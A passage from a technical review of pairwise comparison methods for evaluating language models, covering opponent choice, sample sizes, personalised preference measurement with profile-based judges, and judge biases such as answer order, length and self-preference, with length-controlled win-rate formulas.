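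Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of opponent matters about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with the human ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the opponent's importance, because there were 22 opponents and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger group are usually further apart. However, evaluators often pick the strongest model available as the opponent, which was the worst choice in this experiment.

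A small trial can identify a bad opponent in advance. With ten prompts and at least eight models, the estimated share of informative comparisons correlated above 0.91 with the share on the full benchmark. The researchers recommend running such a trial and publishing the share with the results.

### How many prompts a fixed opponent needs

The wasted comparisons also limit how small a difference the benchmark can detect. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that A is better than B and looks only at the informative prompts, where the two got different verdicts against the opponent. If the models are equally good, each should do better on half of them. Let p be the share on which A really does better. The number of informative prompts needed is approximately

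n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5)]².

The 1.645 allows at most a 5% chance of declaring A better when the models are equal. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is 0.8225 + 0.4187 = 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.8, and squaring that gives 617.

Those 617 prompts all have to be informative. If only 45% are, as with o3, the evaluator needs 617/0.45, or about 1,372 prompts. Arena-Hard has 750. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give these figures for larger advantages:

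| Informative prompts on which A does better | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

By the same formula, Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55% advantage, even with the best opponent. They can detect an advantage of about 56% with the best opponent and 57% with o3. So the benchmark can separate models that differ clearly, but not ones that are close. If there are no ties, a 55% to 45% advantage on 45% of prompts is a difference of 4.5 points in win rate. A ranking based on o3 can't reliably separate models with smaller gaps.

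The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the evaluator knew beforehand which model should be better, and it leaves out verdicts that would change if the judge ran again. Without knowing which model should be better, 617 becomes 783, and the total with o3 rises to about 1,740. But a test that takes the size of each win into account needs fewer prompts (930 instead of 1,143 in the researchers' simulation).

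Comparing two models directly takes far fewer comparisons. If the judge never declares a tie, every prompt is informative, and 617 comparisons can detect a 55% win rate. Comparing each model with o3 instead takes 1,372 prompts per model, or 2,744 comparisons in total. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a third-party opponent when there is a natural one, such as the existing method that a new training method is meant to improve. By this standard, He and colleagues should have compared their two training methods directly. Even with three models, comparing all pairs takes no more comparisons than comparing each with a fixed opponent, so a fixed opponent makes sense mainly for ranking many models.

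### When an expert's answer is the right opponent

Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, more than to rank models. The professional is the natural opponent for that question, and a middling model would be no substitute. The comparison answers the question directly, so it doesn't depend on preferences being transitive. If the professional almost always lost, that would still be a useful result, because it would show that judges usually prefer the model's work.

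This is a good defence of GDPval, but only for the tasks it contains. OpenAI says that the benchmark gives a model one attempt and doesn't test whether it can build up context or improve a draft. The opponent is also one professional's finished product, so a model that beats it might have lost to a better professional. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Two models that lose 15% of comparisons get the same score even if one loses on formatting and the other on an error that would cost a client money.

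There is some evidence on whether GDPval results carry over to real use. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that businesses' use of its newer models grew faster where those models had improved more on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance.

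The defence is weaker when people use GDPval scores to rank models, as OpenAI invites them to do with its table of results. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0%. If their results were independent, exactly one of them would lose to the expert in about 27% of cases, far below the 45% that made o3 a poor opponent. Real results are even less informative if the same tasks are hard for both models. A gap of 1.9 points on a few hundred tasks can't show which model is better, and the problem will get worse as models improve.

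Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human opponent with increasingly strong models, so that the benchmark can always measure further improvement. That would help with ranking, but a win rate against last year's best model doesn't measure how a candidate compares with a professional. Evaluators could also compare the new opponent with the experts and combine the two win rates, but they would again have to assume that the candidate's win rate against the experts can be inferred from the other two comparisons. It seems better to keep the expert opponent for comparing models with professionals, and to rank the leading models by comparing them directly with each other.

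## Measuring what one person prefers

The win rates described so far combine verdicts from many prompts, and often from many people. If "better" always means better for someone, evaluators have to find out what that person prefers.

### A 60% win rate that describes nobody

Suppose 100 people compare answers from models A and B, and 60 always prefer A while the other 40 always prefer B. A's pooled win rate is 60%, but nobody chooses A 60% of the time.

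In another group, every person might choose A 60% of the time. The pooled win rate is the same, but the best decision is different. In the first group, a company that gives everyone A satisfies 60 people, while one that matches each person to a model satisfies all 100. In the second group, everyone chooses A more often than B, so matching people to models is no better than giving everyone A.

Distinguishing the two groups takes two verdicts from each person. A person's two verdicts always agree in the first group, but agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time in the second. The evaluator therefore needs to know which verdicts came from the same person. Chatbot Arena's pooled ranking doesn't use that information. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), the site's method for choosing which models to compare also doesn't depend on who is voting.

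Users with the same taste can prefer different models because they ask for different things. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that the Arena's rankings change substantially from one category of prompt to another. Someone who mostly asks for code and someone who mostly asks for poems could therefore agree about every answer and still have different favourite models.

### Asking the person

The most direct way to adapt pairwise comparison to one person is to have them judge answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's users do, and to keep their verdicts separate from everyone else's.

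In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the individual preferences of 530 people who had contributed two years earlier to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves, said what they wanted from AI and rated answers to their own prompts. The returning participants compared four models. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a few extra parameters for each participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions.

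When participants saw one answer from each model, they chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. Chance would give each 25%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore came from learning what this varied group liked in common. Individual training added 3.3 points, which was borderline statistically significant. People's preferences evidently overlap much more than in the example with two camps, at least for these models and topics.

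The description did harm mainly because it led to shorter answers. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models. They also found that participants tended to reward flattery, so what a person chooses on the spot does not always serve them well.

A person's choices can reveal a preference only if the answers offered differ in that respect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but their choices can't show this difference if every candidate is secular. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences between traditional and secular values varied widely. However, four answers sampled from the same model included one with traditional values only 15% of the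 time on average. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised that to 60%. Evaluators should therefore check that the pairs differ in ways the person might care about.

### What twenty comparisons can show

Asking a person to compare answers takes a lot of their time. The PRISM-X session lasted 52 minutes on average and covered four topics. Most people will give a few dozen verdicts at best, which is too few to conclude much about what they prefer.

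Suppose someone compares A and B on 20 prompts and prefers A on 13 of them. The win rate is 65%, but a person with no preference at all would choose A at least 13 times in 20 about 13% of the time. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p from n comparisons, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a person prefers answers from A over those from B in 13 of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for their rate of preferring A runs from 43% to 82%. The person may slightly prefer B or strongly prefer A. Ruling out an even split at this confidence level would take about 43 comparisons with the same win rate.

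Twenty comparisons per person is a realistic number. PRISM contains about 19.5 per person, according to *EXACT* (2026), a method for adapting answers to individual users. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected, has more comparisons from some people. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) selected 200 of the dataset's English-language users who had at least 50 comparisons each, and their median was 225. A 65% win rate over 225 independent comparisons has an interval of 59% to 71%.

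However, these pairs are not fully independent. People in Community Alignment chose the best of four answers, and each choice can be counted as three pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) turns 3,144 choices into 9,432 pairs this way. If 225 pairs represent only 75 decisions, the interval is closer to 54% to 75%.

Sparse data can also make people look more different than they are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each user's votes. The correlation between each user's ranking and the pooled one averaged 0.04, and they conclude that the pooled ranking is almost uninformative about most users' preferences.

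That conclusion is too strong. These users wrote 59 different prompts each on average, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. With so few votes, a model that won its only two comparisons can rank above one that won nine of ten. When Gârbacea and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it a little after each vote, so a model the user has rarely seen stays near the middle. Since the votes were the same, much of the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the method. To find out how much users really differ, one could generate the same number of votes per user from the pooled ranking and see how far the correlation drops through chance alone.

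### Combining shared and personal strengths

A statistical model can use other people's verdicts to fill the gaps in one person's. In the individual-level Bradley–Terry model, item i has a shared strength θi and person u has a personal adjustment to it, dui. The probability that person u prefers i to j is

P = 1/(1 + exp[(θj + duj) − (θi + dui)]).

*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) attributes this split to a 2001 paper by Böckenholt. The adjustments follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which is estimated from everyone's verdicts together. Fitting the model means finding the strengths and adjustments that make

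log-probability of the verdicts − Σ dui²/(2τ²)

as large as possible. The second term penalises every departure from the group. A person with many consistent verdicts can outweigh the penalty, but a person with few stays close to the shared strengths.

A simplified case with two models shows the size of the effect. Suppose the group prefers B 60% of the time, so that A's lead in strength is ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, and individual leads vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.5. One person prefers A on 13 prompts out of 20. Their own record implies a lead of ln(13/7) = 0.62, with a standard error of √(1/13 + 1/7) = 0.47. The best estimate is approximately a weighted average of 0.62 and −0.41, and the weight on the person's own record is

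0.5²/(0.5² + 0.47²) = 0.53.

That gives a lead of 0.14, or a 53% chance that this person prefers A on a new prompt. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer records.

| Comparisons won by A | Person's own win rate | Weight on own record | Estimated chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 0.14 | 44% |
| 13 of 20 | 65% | 0.53 | 53% |
| 130 of 200 | 65% | 0.92 | 63% |

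After three comparisons, the model still predicts that the person will prefer B, although they have chosen A twice. This is usually sensible, because two choices out of three are weak evidence that someone differs from the group. But people with unusual tastes therefore get the least accurate estimates until they have made many comparisons.

The normal distribution makes this worse if people fall into camps. In the group where 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, it puts most people near the middle, where there is nobody, and pulls the estimate for each newcomer towards it. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a system that instead learns several typical patterns of preference from earlier users and works out during a session which ones fit the new user. In simulations, it eliminated 44% to 48% of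 the avoidable loss from showing users random pairs of answers.

Another option is to pull the estimate towards what the person says about themselves. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, described options by a small number of named qualities, such as a film's emotional depth, and estimated a weight w on each quality for each participant. After each choice, participants saw what the software had inferred, for example that they love emotional films, and could correct it. The researchers averaged these corrections into a second set of weights, w̄, and chose w to minimise

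−log-probability of the choices + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖².

The last term pulls the estimate towards the person's own account, and μ sets how strongly. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections improved predictions of choices that the software had not been given. With a correction, a person can state directly what the software might otherwise need dozens of comparisons to infer.

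### References that the person writes or picks

A personal reference answer is another way to learn more from each response. For each prompt, the person writes the answer they would have liked or picks the best of several. The evaluator can then use it as an opponent, a guide or a key, as described earlier.

In the pothos example, someone in a hurry might choose the one-line reference, while a keen gardener might choose a paragraph that explains how wet soil suffocates roots. A judge told to pick the candidate more similar to the reference could reach opposite verdicts on the same two candidates, depending on whose reference it was given, and each verdict could be right for the person who chose the reference. The judge can also infer several preferences from one reference, including length, tone and level of detail.

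People ask questions because they don't know the answer. The person with the pothos can describe the kind of reply they want but can't explain why the leaves are yellow, and if they pick a reply from a list, they may pick one that sounds confident but is wrong. It seems safer to take the style from the person's reference and the facts from an expert's.

There is little direct evidence on how well such references work. *HyperTrace* (2026), which updates a user's profile during a conversation, evaluates its adapted responses against the candidate the user chose and the ones they rejected. LaMP-QA, a benchmark described in *P-GenRM* (2026), uses a user's detailed written account of what they need from an answer. A language model turns the account into a list of criteria, people check the list, and the judge scores each answer on how well it meets the criteria. This avoids much of the narrowness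 of a single reference, because two very different answers can meet the same need.

People seem willing to provide this sort of information. Participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

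### Judging from a profile

The remaining adaptation replaces the person with a model that has information about them. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, set out a procedure for films and books that would also work for written answers:

1. A language model receives a person's past ratings, with details of each item.
2. It writes a short account of the person's tastes and a set of instructions for judging on their behalf.
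3. The same model, acting as judge, receives both texts with a new item and scores how well the item suits the person. In other versions it sees the past ratings instead, or as well.

In one example, the profile includes a "diverse range of movie preferences" and a liking for complex stories and iconic characters. That could describe a large share of film viewers, so a judge can't use it to tell this viewer from the others.

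In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) asked four models to predict which of two answers a real person had preferred. The models worked from a persona, a description that included demographic details and sometimes the person's own words. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4, the best judge overall, was right 72.8% of the time on PRISM and 63.5% on OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with respondents' answers.

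Dong and colleagues attribute this mainly to personas that lack the relevant information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't reveal what they like to drink. Another of their experiments suggests that the personas contribute very little to GPT-4's accuracy on PRISM. When they cut the persona down to the person's religion, GPT-4 still got 723 of 995 pairs right (72.7%), the same as with the full persona. Their explanation is that many PRISM pairs differ so much in quality that nearly anyone would prefer the same answer. On OpinionQA, where no answer is better in general, accuracy fell from 63% to 59%.

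The judge also stated its certainty from 1 to 100. With a threshold of 80, GPT-4's high-certainty verdicts were right in 108 of 120 cases on PRISM and 385 of 480 on OpinionQA. These were only 12% and 16% of all cases, and accuracy on the rest was about 70% and 60%. On OpinionQA, the number of high-certainty verdicts fell from 480 to 10 when the judge knew only the person's religion, so its stated certainty did drop when information was missing. On PRISM the number fell only from 120 to 92, and 81 of the 92 were right. The judge was probably certain in those cases because one answer was plainly better. An evaluator who keeps only the high-certainty verdicts may therefore end up with the pairs that need no personalisation.

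### When the prompt changes with the person

A persona can change the prompt as well as the judging. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) builds on the way people try out new models, by giving them tasks from their own work and seeing how the answers feel. The researchers wrote four personas with different levels of programming skill. A language model rewrote standard coding problems as each persona might ask them, and language-model judges compared the answers on qualities that mattered to that persona, such as clarity or fit with their workflow. If only one answer contained working code, it won regardless of these qualities. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the persona.

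The table gives GPT-5.1's win rate for two of the personas.

| Opponent | Persona | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

On the original prompts, the judging criteria alone were enough to reverse the winner. Both personas judged answers to the same problems, but GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to write concise solutions, while the smaller model explained itself like a tutor. When the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 adapted and the result reversed again. Neutral rewording changed little, so rewording alone did not cause this second reversal.

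The column that matters to a real beginner depends on how they write their prompts. A beginner who pastes in only the problem gets the model's default style, so the original prompts are the better test for them.

The study gives less reason to believe that actual beginners would agree with these verdicts. The model judges gave the same verdict 78% of the time, with a multi-judge kappa of 0.39. Six graduate students, judging on behalf of the personas, agreed with the models in 89% of cases on the original prompts. The check included only eight comparisons with personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low. Itzhak and colleagues call the check on personalised prompts inconclusive, but the second reversal depends on the verdicts for those prompts. Personalised prompts also differed from the originals in length, constraints and requested style, so the judges may have had their own preferences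 about the longer answers.

### Agreement with other readers of the profile

The students in Itzhak and colleagues' study were not the beginners and developers they judged for, a weakness shared by many checks on personalised judges. Puech and colleagues tested their system on simulated students. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, played each student from a written profile and compared answers from tutors with six different teaching styles. Each comparison combined 16 sampled choices, balanced across both orders of the answers and both ways of labelling them. To validate the judge, two of the researchers read the same profiles and made 204 of the comparisons themselves. The judge agreed with one researcher 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time.

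The judge therefore interprets a profile about as well as a careful person does. This is all that matters for an invented student, who has no preferences beyond what the profile implies. But a real student may have preferences that the profile doesn't imply, such as finding worked examples tedious or liking one tutor's tone for reasons they have never put into words. Two readers of the profile can then agree with each other and both be wrong about the student.

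Dong and colleagues had three outside annotators predict the respondent's answer in each of 300 OpinionQA cases, using the same persona that GPT-4 received. The annotators' majority prediction was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4's prediction was right 62.3%. A judge that always matched the majority prediction would have 100% agreement with the human annotators but would still be wrong about more than a third of the respondents' answers.

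Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, show that the two kinds of test can give different results in the same study. They wrote profiles from people's social media posts and used them to train models. On requests for advice and creative work, a judge that read the profile scored these models higher than models trained with invented profiles, and human raters largely agreed with the judge. But the profiles brought no clear gain in predicting the choices of PRISM participants. Li and colleagues attribute this to PRISM's format, which forced them to compress the profiles into categories. The profiles did help predict people's own ratings of films and books, so information about a person can be useful, but high scores from a judge that has read the profile don't show whether the information was useful.

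### Agreement with the person

A better test compares the judge's choices with the person's actual choices. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values, stated wishes and four conversations, and asked it to rank the models as the participant would.

GPT-4o's rankings matched the preferences of the group extremely well but those of individuals poorly. The model strengths estimated from its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with those estimated from the participants' rankings, although it reversed the top two models. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own inconsistency explains only part of this shortfall, since the favourite according to their ratings matched the favourite in their ranking 68.8% of the time. The order of the conversations also affected GPT-4o's rankings. It ranked the first conversation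 best in 33.8% of cases and the last in 15.0%, while the participants slightly favoured the last.

The two results are compatible because errors about individuals can cancel out. In the group where 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, a judge could pick A at random 60% of the time, regardless of whom it is judging for. It would reproduce the pooled win rate exactly but be right about individuals only 52% of the time. A correlation of 0.99 with a pooled ranking is therefore no evidence that a judge can personalise.

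When GPT-4o also played the participant in the conversations, it picked the favourite only 32.3% of the time. Participants chose the most popular model in 31.8% of their opening rounds, so naming that model every time might have done about as well.

Past verdicts seem to help slightly more than descriptions. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". The annotators watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. A judge then saw between one and eight of an annotator's past verdicts, with or without the explanations, and predicted new ones.

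The recommended setup gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of an annotator's verdicts, each with an explanation. It predicted which answer the annotator would judge less harmful with 58.1% accuracy and which more helpful with 55.8%, up from 48.2% and 50.0% with no information about the annotator. Verdicts without explanations helped less. Averaged over all setups, accuracy was higher with an annotator's own examples than with someone else's, by 2.8 points for harm and 4.4 for helpfulness, so some of the gain came from information specific to the annotator.

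But He and colleagues also tried a much simpler predictor that always guesses the annotator's most common label, and on average their judges did not significantly beat it. They point out that when an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted the verdict correctly about 36% of the time, whereas a judge that follows the majority would always be wrong. However, this is only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. Annotators who often disagreed with others would gain most from a personalised judge, but they were the hardest to predict.

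These judges are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones may do better, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every domain. Models given no profile also scored above chance, partly because personal preferences overlap with general quality.

An accuracy of 70% or 75% therefore means little unless the evaluator also knows how accurate the judge is without the profile, or with another person's. The person's most common verdict and the most popular answer are also worth trying as predictors, since both are easy to compute. If a profile-based judge can't beat all of these on choices it has not seen, the evaluator would do better to use the pooled ranking and spend the money on asking the person a few more questions.

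## Whether verdicts follow quality or appearance

Sceptics of pairwise comparison say that judges wrongly reward an answer's place on the page, its length, its formatting and, when the judge is a model, its resemblance to the judge's own writing. Defenders reply that evaluators mostly want to rank models, and that the rankings are still roughly right. Both can be right about what they measured, because the sceptics usually study individual verdicts while the defenders study rankings built from thousands of them.

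### The order of the answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and asked three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in only 24%.

Later judges can still be very sensitive to order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and had to name a winner. The table gives the share of pairs for which swapping the summaries reversed the verdict.

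| Judge | Article shown before the summaries | Article shown after them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came first. When the article came last, its more common error was to choose the second summary both times. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and apply the same correction to every prompt layout.

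The summaries were similar in length and close to paraphrases of each other, so position could affect the verdict more than it does on most pairs. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers, which vary more, showing each pair in both orders and measuring how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

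This measure can hide reversals. Let p1 be the share of pairs on which a judge picks whichever answer is shown first in both orders, and p2 the share on which it picks whichever is shown second. Without ties, the measure equals |p1 − p2|/2. In the summary experiment, GPT-4o-mini had p1 = 10.7% and p2 = 17.3% with the article first, so the measure was only 3.3 points, although 28% of its verdicts reversed.

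Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie. This change alone made the judges less consistent in six of eight settings, often because they declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Having the judges analyse each summary separately, then compare the two on four criteria with ties allowed, worked better. It cut inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging on the same criteria without separate analysis or ties. But the improvement came mainly from the judges declaring ties, which they did in most cases. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases.

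### Length and formatting

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor longer answers by padding 23 answers that contained lists. They put a reworded copy of each list before the original, which added words but no information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model rated the padded answer better 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

In the summary experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when the models chose their own lengths. The researchers then had a program count the words in each summary and request revisions until the length was within 10% of a target. The longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. However, one of the four models wrote first drafts with a median length of only 23% of the target. A summary that short leaves out a lot, so some of the longer summaries probably deserved to win.

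*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests separately whether judges prefer longer answers and whether they prefer more complete ones. Some pairs compare an answer with a padded version of itself, and others compare a complete answer with a cut-off one. Three of the five judges favoured the padded version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude leaned slightly against it, at −0.12. The three that favoured padding also picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful but rewarded it even when it wasn't.

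Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, since even a fair judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer. They used one set of instructions with the models' reasoning turned off, and they warn that the result may not hold elsewhere. Length bias has not disappeared, since the summary experiment found a correlation of about 0.25.

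People have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, changed when the site's operators adjusted for length and formatting. They had wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

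### Familiar writing and familiar languages

Showing that a judge favours its own answers is harder, because those answers may actually be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and the early Claude model gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to tell whether the judges really favoured their own answers.

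*Play Favorites* (2025) used human scores to control for answer quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers and those of related models, and adjusting for length barely changed the estimates of this bias. Llama models scored their own answers too low on faithfulness. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studied judging by criteria and found that the bias was strongest for answers the judge recognised as its own.

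*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers another explanation for some of these results. A judge that got a hard question wrong may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. One can test for this by replacing the judge's answer with a wrong answer from an equally capable model. Self-preference is then how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answer than the other model's. This comparison seems right because judges do so badly on questions they can't answer.

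Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only judge that had also written summaries. It gave its own summaries a win rate within 1.5 points of the rate the other judges gave them. Judges differed far more over other models' summaries. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rated one Qwen model 13 to 15 points above the other judges' average. Avoiding judges that compete in the ranking is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't stop a judge from favouring another model's work.

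Judges can also favour a language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, with one in English and one in another language. They measured the bias as

accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct.

A judge with no language preference would score about zero. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, some judges still almost always favoured English, while one trained for multilingual judging almost always favoured the other language. Each text's predictability to the judge explained only part of the effect.

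### Adjusting a win rate for length

Evaluators can estimate the effect of length from the verdicts and then subtract it. AlpacaEval does this for its length-controlled win rates, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced. For each candidate model, a program fits a formula for the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer to prompt x:

P = σ(θ + φ tanh(Δ) + ψγx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

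Here θ is the candidate's lead in ability over the opponent. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The last term allows for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. The tanh function levels off as Δ grows, so the first hundred extra words affect the verdict more than the tenth hundred.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero and averages P over all prompts. Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 1 and the last term is zero. If the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer, tanh(1) is 0.76 and P is σ(0.96), or 72%. Without the length term, P is σ(0.2), or 55%, so the adjustment attributes the other 17 points to length.

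The formula can estimate φ only if the difference in length varies between prompts. If a candidate's answers were always longer by the same amount, the verdicts could not show whether it was winning through ability or length.

Rankings that compare many models with each other add similar terms to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that model i beats model j becomes

P = 1/(1 + exp(θj − θi − w·x)).

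The list x holds the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The list w holds a weight for each difference, and w·x is the weighted sum of the differences. The program estimates the weights together with the models' strengths θ, but the ranking uses only θ. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, explains that the length difference gets its own score, as if it were another competitor.

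The same formula can adjust for other features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes another ranking based on users' votes, also adjusts for loading time. The adjustment needs no new verdicts. For example, *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares training methods on Arena-Hard's standard and length-controlled scores, both calculated from the same judgments.

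*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the model judge had given length more weight than human voters did, but weaker evidence that the new ranking is closer to real quality, because those voters also reward length and formatting.

### When the extra words are useful

These formulas subtract the effect of everything that correlates with length, including useful content. Suppose a model's advice about a yellowing pothos always includes one more useful check than its rival's, such as whether the pot drains. Each check takes 30 words and adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning, and length itself doesn't affect the verdicts. The model should win σ(0.4), or about 60%, of comparisons.

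The formula has no term for useful checks. If longer answers contain more of them throughout the data, it will attribute the 0.4 that came from the checks to every 30 words of length. The adjustment then lowers the better model's win rate to 50%. The effect is smaller when length and usefulness are less closely linked, but the verdicts alone don't show how close the link is. Arena's *sentiment control*, which describes the adjustment for tone, acknowledges the same limit: a positive tone may go along with better answers.

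Experts' verdicts don't settle the matter either. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, and practising lawyers compared the results. The answer meant to be better won about 67% of comparisons. When that answer was also longer, the lawyers may have been swayed by its length, or it may have contained more that a lawyer could use, and the verdict would be the same in both cases.

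Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, altered one feature of an answer at a time, for instance by adding an invented citation, and checked whether the verdict changed. If the content stays the same, a change in the verdict must come from the alteration or from the judge's inconsistency. This experiment identifies a bias more reliably than a regression can, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's past win rate came from that bias. Asking all models to write answers of similar length avoids some of the statistical problem, but it hides a model's ability to choose a suitable length.

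It seems best to publish both the raw and length-adjusted rankings. A model that leads both probably deserves to rank first. If a model leads only the raw ranking, someone needs to read a sample of its answers to see whether the extra length was useful.

### Rankings checked against known answers

The defenders' best evidence comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), which tests whether pairwise comparisons rank models in the same order as accuracy does on five benchmarks with known answers. Remeli and Hardt removed the options from any multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out an answer.

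The judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, saw two answers but not the reference answer. It had to choose the one it was more confident was correct, and it couldn't declare a tie. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and counted how many pairs of models came out in the wrong order, which would be half of them if the judge were guessing.

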